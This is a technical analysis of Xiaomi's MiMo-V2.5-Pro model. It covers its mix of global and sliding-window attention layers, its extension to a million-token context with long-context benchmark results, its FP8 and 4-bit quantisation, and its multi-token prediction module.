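With only five global layers, the losses were large everywhere. Part of the gap may be because the baseline, an 80-billion-parameter full-attention model, also had learned gates on its attention output, but the gates alone are unlikely to account for 21 points on RULER.

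In *HySparse2*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (September 2026) tested the hybrid again at the same size. They gave it nine global layers out of 49 because fewer than nine caused a significant loss of accuracy. It scored 61.5 on MMLU and 60.9 on DROP, which was 6.6 and 13.1 points higher than the version with five. They also changed other parts of the model and training, so the extra global layers don't account for the whole gain. The HySparse model, which had five global layers in both papers, gained 2.3 and 7.3 points. Subtracting those gains leaves about 4 points on MMLU and 6 on DROP as a rough estimate of the effect of the four extra layers.

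Ten of V2.5-Pro's layers are global, or 14 percent of the total. That is between the 10 percent that clearly damaged the 80-billion-parameter hybrid and the 18 percent that Xiaomi found acceptable. Its predecessor, V2-Flash, has nine global layers, or 19 percent. None of these experiments shows whether the share or the number of global layers matters. V2.5-Pro is at greater risk of damage than V2-Flash if the share matters, but at slightly less risk if the number does.

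Research on hybrids with linear attention has found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, tried several ratios of linear to full-attention layers. Perplexity was best at 3:1, at 5.65. At 7:1 it was 5.70, still better than the 5.77 of full attention alone, but *What Broke & Why* says retrieval suffers at that ratio. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) likewise found that more full attention helps the model recall facts from the text, while the ratio makes little difference to general language modelling.

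A linear-attention layer keeps a compressed memory of the whole text, while a layer with a 128-token window gets information from outside that window only through earlier layers. So at the same ratio, V2.5-Pro's global layers probably have to supply more long-range information than Kimi Linear's do.

Linear attention isn't always better than a short window for the layers that don't use full attention, however. When the Microsoft-led team compared its training-free windows with models that others had converted to linear attention, the windows had the higher average on short benchmarks in nine of 11 cases. They also did better at finding a planted fact in 4,000 tokens. On the hardest version of this test, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 17 percent of the time with a 128-token window and nearly 100 percent with full attention, while the two converted models succeeded less than 2 percent of the time.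 None of the windowed or converted models had any full-attention layers left, and none had been trained with windows or linear attention from the start, so the ranking may not carry over to hybrids like V2.5-Pro and Kimi Linear.

### What Xiaomi changed next

The V2-Flash report said that the hybrid could surpass full attention. Wei and colleagues now call full attention in every layer the strongest reference in their evaluation, and they judge the number of global layers by how close it keeps a more efficient model to that reference.

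Their new design keeps a small number of global layers and gives many of the others access to distant text. A global layer computes its attention scores as usual. The layers after it reuse its cache and attend to the 1,024 tokens with the highest scores, along with the 128 most recent ones. These layers can attend to a definition from 400,000 tokens earlier if its tokens are among those 1,024.

On NoLiMa, this model scored 49.8 and the hybrid with nine global layers scored 30.1. After further training on agent data, it scored 58.5 on a harder version of RULER at 256,000 tokens, compared with 35.7 for the hybrid. Its FP8 cache for a million tokens was also smaller, at 2.7 GB compared with 12.1 GB. This model retrieved far more than the hybrid despite having fewer global layers, but the paper includes no full-attention scores for these tests, so the results don't show how much the hybrid loses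 to full attention.

On short tasks, the hybrid scored higher than the new model by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 1.9 on MATH and 2.9 on the Python benchmark MBPP+.

Xiaomi kept the window at 128 tokens when it tried to fix the retrieval problem. Half of the new model still uses 128-token sliding-window layers between its global ones, and the other half always selects the latest 128 tokens. The evidence for always including those tokens is mixed. When the researchers selected tokens by attention score alone, the BBH score fell by 2.1 points and the RULER score by 5.3, but scores on five of the other seven reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 2.1 points. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi released in the same month, doesn't use the new design.

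## How was the context extended to a million tokens, and how well does the model use it?

Xiaomi pre-trained V2.5-Pro on sequences of 32K (32,768) tokens and extended the context later. The base model, which Xiaomi released for others to fine-tune, accepts 256K tokens, and the final model accepts a million. In Xiaomi's test, the final model still completes part of the task at a million tokens, where its predecessor V2-Pro scored zero, but it does clearly worse at a million than at half a million. An independent test found that the model made many errors on much shorter texts when the surrounding text resembled the task.

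Starting with short sequences saves computation because the work in the global layers grows with the length of the text. It also suits the available data, since few documents are close to a million tokens long.

### How V2-Flash got from 32K to 256K

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives a detailed recipe for V2-Flash. Xiaomi pre-trained the model on 27 trillion tokens and used long sequences only for the last trillion. For that stage, Xiaomi lengthened the sequences eightfold, to 262,144 tokens, and used more texts with long-range dependencies. It also cut the number of sequences per training step from 2,048 to 256, so each step still contained about 67 million tokens. The stage took roughly 15,000 steps.

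At the same time, Xiaomi raised the rotary base of the global layers from 640,000 to 5 million. The sliding-window layers kept their base of 10,000.

A larger base slows most of the rotating pairs of numbers that encode distance. With a base of 640,000, the slowest pair turns by at most 4.5 degrees over 32K tokens. Over 256K tokens, it would turn by up to 36 degrees, and the global layers would not have been trained on most of those angles. The table gives the largest turn for other combinations of base and length.

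| Base of the global layers | Context | Largest turn of the slowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 (V2-Flash, first stage) | 32K | 4.5° |
| 640,000 | 256K | 36° |
| 5 million (V2-Flash, last stage) | 256K | 4.9° |
| 5 million | 1M | 19° |
| 10 million (V2.5-Pro) | 1M | 9.9° |

V2-Flash's base rose 7.8-fold while its context grew eightfold, so the slowest pair stayed almost entirely within the angles it had already covered. Xiaomi doesn't explain how it chose the numbers, but this is a likely reason. The fastest 21 pairs had already covered every angle, since they made at least one full turn within 32K tokens, but some pairs in between still reached new angles. The larger base also slowed every pair except the fastest, by a factor of up to 7.3, so the global layers needed more training to adjust.

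When V2.5-Pro's context grew, only its ten global layers had to adapt to new distances between tokens. The sliding-window layers never attend across more than 127 tokens, and they had trained on all of those distances from the start. In a model with only global layers, all 70 would have had to adapt.

A longer text also has more tokens competing for attention in the global layers, and changing the base doesn't solve this. Suppose a head gives the one relevant token a score of 12 and every other token a score of 0. Among 32K tokens, the relevant one gets 83 percent of the weight. Among a million, it gets 13 percent, so most of what the head passes on comes from irrelevant tokens. To get back to 83 percent, the relevant token's score would have to be about 3.5 points higher. A model therefore has to learn to score the relevant token further above the rest, and it probably needs to train on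 long texts to do so.

### What Xiaomi has disclosed about V2.5-Pro

Xiaomi has published V2.5-Pro's three context lengths and final rotary bases, but not how many tokens the model was trained on at each length, what the long texts were, or whether the base rose in steps. The amount of training at a million tokens would be especially useful to know, because the model has to learn larger rotation angles than V2-Flash from very long sequences. V2.5-Pro has twice the global base of V2-Flash but four times the context, so its slowest rotary pair turns about twice as far at its full context length.

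Two related models give an idea of what Xiaomi probably did. According to the model card for the smaller V2.5, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, the context grew from 32K to 256K and then to a million during supervised fine-tuning and agent training. (The same card lists a 256K context for the base model, which comes before that stage, so the exact order is unclear.)

V2.6-Pro has the same 70-layer layout as V2.5-Pro, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes its training in more detail. Xiaomi extended the context from 32K to 256K tokens partway through pre-training. In mid-training, it then used 256K for most of the computation and a million only in the final stage. Reinforcement learning used contexts of up to a million tokens, although sequences averaged only about 110,000 to 150,000.

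V2.5-Pro's base model also has a 256K-token context limit, so Xiaomi very likely extended it the same way, adding the longest sequences only after pre-training. If the proportions were similar, sequences near a million tokens made up a small part of its training.

### How V2-Flash did at up to 256K

The V2-Flash report tests the base model on two kinds of long-context task. In NIAH-Multi, the model must retrieve several facts, or "needles", hidden in a long text. In GSM-Infinite, it must solve arithmetic problems embedded in long, distracting texts. Xiaomi used the hard version of GSM-Infinite, with problems of two to ten operations. The table compares only base models, and a dash means there is no score.

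| Test | Context | V2-Flash | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAH-Multi | 32K | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 85.6 |
| NIAH-Multi | 64K | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 85.9 |
| NIAH-Multi | 128K | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 94.3 |
| NIAH-Multi | 256K | 96.7 | – | – | – |
| GSM-Infinite | 16K | 37.7 | 34.6 | 41.5 | 50.4 |
| GSM-Infinite | 32K | 33.7 | 26.1 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| GSM-Infinite | 64K | 31.5 | 16.0 | 34.7 | 32.6 |
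| GSM-Infinite | 128K | 29.0 | 8.8 | 28.7 | 25.7 |

V2-Flash found almost all the needles, even at 256K. Xiaomi notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's low needle scores may only mean that it didn't follow the prompt. At 128K, V2-Flash found 98.6 percent of the needles but solved only 29 percent of the arithmetic problems, which also required reasoning. Length accounts for only part of that gap, since V2-Flash solved just 37.7 percent of the problems at 16K.

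Xiaomi calls V2-Flash's decline on GSM-Infinite minimal, though the model lost 23 percent of its 16K score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp lost 49 percent, and Xiaomi suggests that its sparse attention, which attends only to selected tokens, has an intrinsic disadvantage with noisy inputs. But Kimi-K2 has full attention in every layer and lost 75 percent, so the type of attention can't be the only cause. DeepSeek-V3.1, which also uses full attention, was ahead of V2-Flash up to 64K and level with it at 128K. The models also differ in their training, so these scores can't show how much of the difference is due to attention.

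After post-training, V2-Flash did less well on MRCR, the test with similar passages in a long chat. Wizwand's five-model leaderboard, *Long Context on MRCR*, lists it fourth at 45.7, just ahead of Kimi-K2 Thinking at 44.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score about ten points higher, and Gemini 3.0 Pro leads with 89.7.

### GraphWalks at half a million and a million tokens

For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi reports results on GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI. The prompt lists the connections, or edges, of a graph whose nodes have random names made of hexadecimal digits. The model then has to answer a question about the graph. A tiny version, with letters as names, might list these five edges:

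A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → B

In the "parents" task, the model lists every node with an edge leading to a given node. The parents of B are A and E. The other task is a breadth-first search, in which the model lists all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. To find the nodes two steps from A, the model first looks up the edges that start at A, which lead to B and C. It then looks up the edges that start at B and C, which lead to D and E. The names are random, so the model can't guess an edge it fails to find. In a prompt of a million tokens, two edges needed for the same answer may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

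*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) documents that an older version of the prompt asked for nodes "at most" a certain number of steps away, while the current one asks for nodes at exactly that depth. Under the old wording, the answer in the example would also include B and C. Xiaomi used the exact-depth version, with corrections that Anthropic had described, so its scores aren't comparable with results from the older prompt.

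| Model | Context | Breadth-first search | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5-Pro | 512K | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| V2.5-Pro | 1M | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| V2-Pro | 1M | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Breadth-first search is the harder task at both lengths, as expected, since each round of lookups depends on the one before and a missed edge causes errors in the later rounds that depend on it. Each round also needs another global layer, unless the model writes down intermediate results.

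Between 512K and a million tokens, both scores fell by about a third. This is a little surprising, because errors should add up over several rounds and make the breadth-first search score fall faster. The model may have failed completely on some of the longest prompts, which would lower both scores alike. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how it scored partly correct lists, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

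*LEAPS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for pattern learning and state tracking, argues that GraphWalks and MRCR test only recall. This is fair for the parents task. Breadth-first search requires more than recall because the model has to work out what to look up next, but the edges never change within the prompt. A coding agent also has to notice when an edit has made an earlier version of a file obsolete, which GraphWalks doesn't test.

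### Accepting a million tokens and using them

V2-Pro's zeros show that an advertised context length doesn't guarantee good performance at that length. Aigazine reported that V2-Pro was listed with a context of up to a million tokens before its official launch, but according to Xiaomi, its GraphWalks scores dropped rapidly beyond 128K.

Software can easily be set to accept longer inputs, since rotary encoding produces an angle for any distance, but the model may not have learned to use those angles. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* reports a similar case, in which a transformer trained on sequences of 73,728 tokens was tested on a version of MRCR with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. Even with its rotary encoding stretched by a method called YaRN, the transformer scored zero on every input longer than 2 million tokens.

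A model that can retrieve information from far back in its context may still fail to use it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with prompts of about 1.03 million tokens. The model could retrieve the relevant information in all 50 cases, but it used that information to interpret a phrase correctly in only 44.

V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro may well have the same layers, in which case the improvement came from training or from a different rotary base. But Xiaomi never published V2-Pro's exact layout, so a change in architecture could have contributed. V2-Pro's score of exactly zero on both tasks looks more like the result of barely any training at that length than of slightly too few global layers.

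V2.5-Pro's scores show that ten global layers are enough for some reasoning across a million tokens, but not how a model with 70 global layers would have done after the same training.

### Independent tests

Independent long-context results for V2.5-Pro are scarce, and some are misleading. Dataconomy (2026) cites the testing company Artificial Analysis for V2-Pro's score of 60.7 percent on a test of long-context reasoning. Design for Online's *Xiaomi* page, citing the same company, gives V2.5-Pro only 35 percent. The page also gives V2.5-Pro an overall intelligence score of 35.6, compared with V2-Pro's 49.2, so its V2.5-Pro figures are probably for the model with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The reasoning setting can make a large difference. On MRCR at a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 83.5 for V4-Pro in its maximum reasoning mode and 44.7 in its lowest.

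The most informative independent test comes from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They placed a school maths problem from GSM8K either in the middle or at the end of a long text. In one version, the rest of the text was other maths problems with worked solutions, and in another it was the same kind of problems without solutions. They used 50 problems per condition and ran V2.5-Pro through Xiaomi's API with reasoning turned on.

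The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the problem at the end and in the middle.

| Filler | Context | V2-Flash | V2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | 8K | 96 / 84 | 98 / 90 | 100 / 98 | 96 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| Solved problems | 32K | 98 / 74 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 98 | 98 / 96 | 96 / 98 |
| Solved problems | 64K | 96 / 8 | 100 / 68 | 100 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 96 / 98 |
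| Unsolved problems | 8K | 98 / 22 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 68 | 98 / 78 | 100 / 64 |
| Unsolved problems | 32K | 96 / 76 | 94 / 50 | 100 / 84 | 98 / 60 | 100 / 60 |
| Unsolved problems | 64K | 98 / 4 | 84 / 30 | 100 / 82 | 98 / 64 | 100 / 50 |

V2.5-Pro scored higher than V2-Flash in the middle position in five of the six conditions, but it had the lowest middle score of the four newer models in all six. With 50 problems, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The drop from 100 to 68 percent passes the strict significance test that Zhang and colleagues applied.

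These errors have more to do with confusing similar problems than with distance. V2.5-Pro's score already fell from 100 to 44 percent in a text of 8,000 tokens, which is short for this model. V2-Flash solved every problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens when the filler was news and Wikipedia articles. When the filler was solved problems, 98 percent of its wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so it had apparently picked the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come more from interference by similar questions than from a general weakness in the middle of a text. They didn't publish the neutral-filler test or the analysis of wrong answers for V2.5-Pro.

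Like Xiaomi's results, these show that V2.5-Pro is better than an earlier MiMo model and tends to get worse with length. But it scored only 30 percent on school maths at 64K, which its 0.92 on the GraphWalks parents task at 512K would not suggest. In GraphWalks, the question comes after the graph, so the model doesn't have to work out which of many similar questions to answer. Xiaomi's published results for V2.5-Pro include none of the seven families of long-context benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues looked for, including needle tests and RULER.

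The test covers only 6 percent of V2.5-Pro's maximum context, but agents do much of their work in that range. Xiaomi reports that V2.5-Pro used about 70,000 tokens per task on the agent benchmark ClawEval. An agent's history is also full of similar material, such as earlier instructions and several versions of the same file.

The sliding windows may be part of the problem. When the model begins its answer, a short question at the end of the prompt is still within the 128-token window, so all 70 layers can attend to it. Only the ten global layers can attend to a question in the middle. But models with full attention in every layer can make such errors too. Qwen2.5-7B, one such model, fell from 94 percent to zero at 64K with solved problems as filler. Zhang and colleagues caution that their test can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

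Repeating the question at the end helped every model tested. At 8K tokens with unsolved problems, V2.5-Pro's score rose from 44 percent back to 100 when a copy of the question followed the text, but only to 68 percent when both copies were in the middle.

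## What does FP8 training change?

In addition to the cache savings from sliding windows, FP8 reduces the memory needed for V2.5-Pro's trillion parameters by storing most weights in one byte instead of two. The model takes up about 1 TB instead of 2 TB and fits on one server with eight H200 chips. Xiaomi also trained the model in FP8, so training already included the rounding. The best evidence that this reduces quality only slightly comes from tests that DeepSeek ran on its own models in 2024. Xiaomi's model card for V2.5-Pro doesn't compare FP8 with 16-bit training.

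### What fits into eight bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation with very few digits. V2.5-Pro uses the E4M3 version of FP8, which has one bit for the sign, four for an exponent e and three for a fraction f:

value = ± 2^(e − 7) × (1 + f/8)

Here e runs from 1 to 15 and f from 0 to 7. The codes with e = 0 stand for zero and small multiples of 1/512. The combination e = 15, f = 7 marks an invalid result, so the largest value is 2⁸ × (1 + 6/8) = 448. The format has only 253 different values. Between 1 and 2 they are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a number by up to 6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training.

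To use this narrow range well, the software divides the numbers in a matrix by a scale that brings the largest one to 448, then multiplies by the scale again afterwards. But a single outlier then determines the scale for every other entry. Suppose a matrix contains 0.008, 0.021, 0.028 and 4,480. The scale is 10, so the small entries become 0.0008, 0.0021 and 0.0028. In that region, E4M3 can represent only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.00195. The table shows the small entries after they are multiplied by the scale again, compared with the results for a block that has its own scale and a largest entry of 0.0448.

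| Original entry | One scale for the whole matrix | Separate scale for a block without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| 0.021 | 0.0195 | 0.0208 |
| 0.028 | 0.0195 | 0.0288 |

This outlier is deliberately extreme. E4M3 keeps all three fraction bits for values down to 1/64, so an entry loses extra precision only if it is more than about 29,000 times smaller than the largest one.

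*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the block scaling that Xiaomi's scheme resembles. Each block of 128 × 128 weights has its own scale. Activations, the numbers that pass through the network, have one scale for every 128 entries of a token's vector. With V2.5-Pro's dimensions, there would be 48 scales for a token's 6,144 numbers and 768 scales for one matrix of an expert. The weight scales add little storage, since a four-byte scale for 16,384 weights adds only 0.02 percent. vLLM's guide confirms that V2.5-Pro's weights use block-wise E4M3, but doesn't give the block size.

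DeepSeek also tried square blocks for activation gradients, which would have simplified the software. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way for about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its training broke down. DeepSeek suspects that some tokens have much larger gradients than others, in which case one such token would set the scale for the 127 others in its square block.

### Which calculations use FP8?

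Training involves three multiplications for each weight matrix. The first computes the layer's output, the second computes how the loss changes with the layer's input, and the third computes how the loss changes with the weights. DeepSeek runs all three in FP8. Earlier recipes used E4M3 for the first and E5M2, which has a wider range but one fewer fraction bit, for the other two. DeepSeek could use E4M3 for all three because the block scales already handle much of the range.

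Adding up the products needs more precision than multiplying them. On Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, the FP8 units keep only about 14 bits of a running total. A total of 10,000 can then change only in steps of 1, so adding 0.4 has no effect. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent.

DeepSeek's remedy is to move the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. The blocks are also 128 entries wide, so the chip can apply their scales at the same moment:

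y = Σ_b s_b × t_b × (Σₖ x̂ₖŵₖ)

The inner sum adds the 128 products of FP8 activations x̂ₖ and weights ŵₖ in block b, and s_b and t_b are their respective scales. For a token vector in V2.5-Pro, b would run from 1 to 48. DeepSeek calls this a compromise forced by the hardware and asks chip makers for more precise sums and built-in support for block scales.

DeepSeek also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training. It applies each update to this copy, then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplications. Neighbouring E4M3 values are 7 to 13 percent apart, and a single training step usually changes a weight by far less, so rounding would erase the change if the weights were stored only in FP8.

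As a result, FP8 doesn't halve the memory needed for training. In DeepSeek's recipe, the master weights and gradients take four bytes each per parameter, and the optimiser's two running averages take two bytes each. For a model the size of V2.5-Pro, that comes to about 12 TB, before counting the FP8 weights. FP8 does reduce computing time, the memory used for stored activations and some of the traffic between chips. For example, DeepSeek sends tokens to their experts in FP8 but returns the results in BF16.

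### What stays in higher precision

DeepSeek keeps the vocabulary matrices, the router, the normalisation steps and the attention calculation in 16 or 32 bits. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiaomi used a similar framework for V2-Flash, with BF16 for the vocabulary matrices and FP32 for the router. It also kept the attention output projections, the matrices that merge the heads, in BF16. DeepSeek seems to have found these matrices sensitive to low precision too, because it stores their inputs in a special 12-bit format for the backward pass.

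The only reason Xiaomi gives for these choices is to improve numerical stability. Precision would matter for the router because a rounding error there can swap the eighth-best expert for the ninth, which sends the token through a different network, while in most matrices it changes the result only slightly.

If V2.5-Pro follows the same scheme, the parts in higher precision have 9 billion parameters. These are less than 1 percent of the model's parameters but more than a fifth of those it uses for each token, which limits how much FP8 can speed up training. With sequences of 32K tokens, the multiplications in FP8 make up about two thirds of the operations in a forward pass. FP8 in theory doubles their speed, which would make the whole pass about 1.5 times as fast.

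### How much quality does FP8 cost?

DeepSeek trained two mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16. The smaller had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation of training. At a loss of 2, a difference of 0.25 percent would change perplexity by half a percent.

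In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek attributes the small difference to the precise sums and the fine-grained scales. It also says that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that successful 8-bit and 4-bit training depends critically on how the values are scaled before rounding.

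*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that DeepSeek's need for custom code suggests earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money. It also calls for rigorous tests of whether new methods match BF16, since a recipe may work only with the architectures and settings its developers tuned it for.

That objection applies to V2.5-Pro, which has narrow windows and learned sinks that DeepSeek's test models lacked. It also has more than four times as many parameters as the larger test model and trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smaller one. Its scores show that a trillion-parameter hybrid can train in FP8 and perform well, but not whether BF16 would have made it slightly better. Finding that out would take a second training run at up to twice the cost.

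### Does the model really fit on one server?

In BF16 throughout, the weights would take up 2.04 TB. In the mixed format, they take up about 1.03 TB:

- experts: 1,000 GB in FP8
- attention: 12 GB in FP8 and 14 GB in BF16
- everything else: about 5 GB, mostly the vocabulary matrices in BF16

The MTP module adds a little more. An independent conversion by avar6, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-Base-gguf*, provides a check on the total. It lists an 8-bit version of the base model at 1,012.92 GiB (1,088 GB). At that format's 8.5 bits per weight, this works out to 1.02 trillion weights.

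On the eight H200s in vLLM's guide, the weights leave roughly 100 GB for the KV cache and working memory. The guide's launch command limits vLLM to 95 percent of the chips' memory, which cuts the remainder to about 41 GB, less than the 54 GB that a full million-token context needs in 16 bits. However, if each chip's 141 GB are binary gigabytes, as is common for memory, the chips hold 7 percent more and the full context fits.

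Other guides leave more room. Xiaomi's launch example uses 16 chips. SGLang's *MiMo-V2.5* guide also recommends two servers of eight for the H200. It reserves 70 percent of the memory for weights and cache, which leaves over 500 GB for the cache. The guide gives the same settings for the H100, but 70 percent of the memory on sixteen 80 GB chips is 896 GB, too little for the weights alone. Both setups are marked as not yet verified. The single-server setup marked as verified uses eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, with 192 GB each.

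### Four bits for the experts

In June 2026, Xiaomi released a version of V2.5-Pro with its experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for a high-speed service. The rest of the model keeps its higher precision. Before scaling, an MXFP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Because there are so few values, the scale has to fit the weights more closely, so each group of 32 shares one. The scale is a power of two stored in eight bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

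With a scale of 1/128, the entries 0.008, 0.021 and 0.028 from the earlier example round to 0.0078, 0.0234 and 0.0313. The errors of up to 12 percent are much larger than in FP8, but none of the entries becomes zero.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) gives two reasons for converting only the experts to MXFP4. They hold the vast majority of the parameters, and they tolerate rounding best. Converting the whole model made it worse at complex reasoning, logic and writing code. Converting only the experts shrinks the weights from 1,031 GB to about 562 GB, and converting the rest would save at most another 20 GB or so.

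The effect on speed depends on how many tokens the model processes at once. For a single token, the chips read about 40 GB of weights instead of 49 GB, only about a fifth less, because half of the active parameters are outside the experts. Eight tokens together use about 60 experts per layer if the router spreads them evenly, and the chips then read 111 GB instead of 184 GB, or 40 percent less.

Xiaomi used quantisation-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while it is still learning, rather than simply rounding the finished weights. For example, the forward pass uses 0.0234 in place of a weight of 0.026, so the loss includes the error from rounding, which training can then reduce. Rounding gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The usual solution is to compute the gradient as if there were no rounding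 and apply it to a precise copy of the weight. Xiaomi doesn't disclose how long it trained the model this way or on what data.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash*, the model card for the 4-bit version, compares it with the FP8 original on five tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | FP8 | MXFP4 experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | agent tasks, solved in all three attempts | 63.8 | 67.8 | +4.0 |
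| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions, with tools | 48.0 | 47.0 | −1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | the same, without tools | 34.0 | 33.0 | −1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | long software tasks | 57.2 | 58.8 | +1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 78.9 | 77.4 | −1.5 |

Three scores fell and two rose, which fits Xiaomi's description of the quality as near-lossless. The drop on SWE-bench Verified is seven or eight of its 500 problems, which chance could easily produce. The largest difference is a gain, which less precise weights are unlikely to have caused. It may be noise or a benefit of the extra training that the FP8 model didn't have. The comparison includes no dedicated long-context test such as GraphWalks.

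The experts may work well at 4 bits even without extra training. For *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-MXFP4* (2026), the chip maker AMD converted the FP8 weights directly to 4 bits and also rounded the activations entering the experts to 4 bits. The model scored 94.24 percent on the school maths test GSM8K both before and after the conversion. But GSM8K is too easy to reveal much damage to complex reasoning or coding, so this result doesn't show that Xiaomi's extra training was unnecessary.

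The 4-bit weights take up 562 GB, about half the memory of eight H200s. Xiaomi ran its high-speed service on one eight-chip server, although the launch example on the 4-bit model card uses 16 chips.

For V2.6, Xiaomi moved the adaptation to 4 bits earlier. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the company used MXFP4 quantisation-aware training during mid-training, between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the model starts reinforcement learning with weights that have already adapted to the rounding.

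## How does the multi-token prediction module work?

The MTP module in V2.5-Pro is a set of three small layers that predict the tokens after the one the main model has just chosen. During training, these predictions give the model more to learn from each stretch of text. During inference, they serve as drafts that take little compute to produce, and the main model checks them together in one pass. This technique, speculative decoding, leaves the main model's output probabilities unchanged, so a bad draft wastes time but doesn't lower the quality of the output.

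### Why predict more than one token?

A language model normally learns to predict only the next token. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* that this favours local patterns and neglects the harder decisions in a text. They added separate output layers that predict the next few tokens in parallel. These layers all use the same hidden state, the vector the main stack of layers produces for the current token. To keep the comparison with next-token models fair, they removed one layer from the main stack for each output layer they added.

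The benefit of multi-token prediction depended on the size of the model and how many tokens it predicted at once. On programming tests, small models did worse than with standard training, while a model with 13 billion parameters solved 12 percent more problems on HumanEval and 17 percent more on MBPP. In models with 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 30.0 to 33.8, but predicting two raised it only to 30.3. On multiple-choice questions in natural language, the two-token model matched the one with standard training, and the four-token model did slightly worse.

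V2-Flash predicted only one extra token in pre-training, so the two-token models are the closest comparison, and they gained very little. In a more recent and more encouraging test at JetBrains, Kojic and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 105 billion tokens, with and without a layer that predicts one extra token. The layer made training take 7 percent longer. The HumanEval score rose from 20.7 to 31.1, a gain of only 17 problems out of 164, and the GSM8K score rose from 30.6 to 33.6. The MBPP score stayed the same, and scores on two of the other tests fell by more than a point. For V2-Flash, Xiaomi cites earlier research on the training benefit instead of running its own comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much the MiMo models gained.

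Parallel output layers can produce inconsistent drafts because each layer predicts its token without access to the others' choices. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", one layer may predict "New" and the next "Angeles". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* addresses this by predicting the extra tokens in sequence. Each module receives the token before the one it predicts, so a module that receives "New" can predict "York". DeepSeek added its module mainly to improve training. It suggests that the extra prediction may lead the model to plan ahead, and notes that users can discard the module after training because the main model works without it.

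The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* acknowledges the training benefit of multi-token prediction but says Xiaomi cares more about faster decoding, and the module's design reflects this.

### What is inside the module?

Each of the three layers, or MTP blocks, is a small transformer layer with sliding-window attention over 128 tokens and a dense feed-forward network. It has two inputs. One is the main model's hidden state, which already contains information from the whole context, and the other is the embedding of a token, its row in the vocabulary table. In DeepSeek's version, which Xiaomi's appears to follow here, a learned matrix M merges them:

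block input = M × [norm(hidden state), norm(token embedding)]

The brackets mean that the software joins the two vectors end to end, after scaling each to a standard size. In V2.5-Pro, this would make a vector of 12,288 numbers, which M reduces to the usual 6,144.

In DeepSeek's design, only the first module receives the main model's hidden state, and each later module would receive the output of the module before it. In Xiaomi's V2-Flash, all three blocks receive the main model's hidden state, which the company says gives them richer information to predict from.

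Xiaomi gives the size of a V2-Flash block as 0.33 billion parameters. The model card for the smaller V2.5, which has the same backbone, lists the MTP module as "329M parameters, 3 layers", which could give the size of the whole module or of one layer. The dimensions show which reading is correct, as the table shows. The V2.5-Pro column is an estimate, since Xiaomi publishes no count for that model. It uses the dimensions in the configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and assumes that the blocks have the same structure as in V2-Flash.

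| Part of one MTP block | V2-Flash, millions of parameters | V2.5-Pro, millions of parameters (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix that merges the inputs | 33.6 | 75.5 |
| Attention | 94.4 | 267.4 |
| Dense feed-forward network | 201.3 | 302.0 |
| Total | 329.3 | 644.9 |

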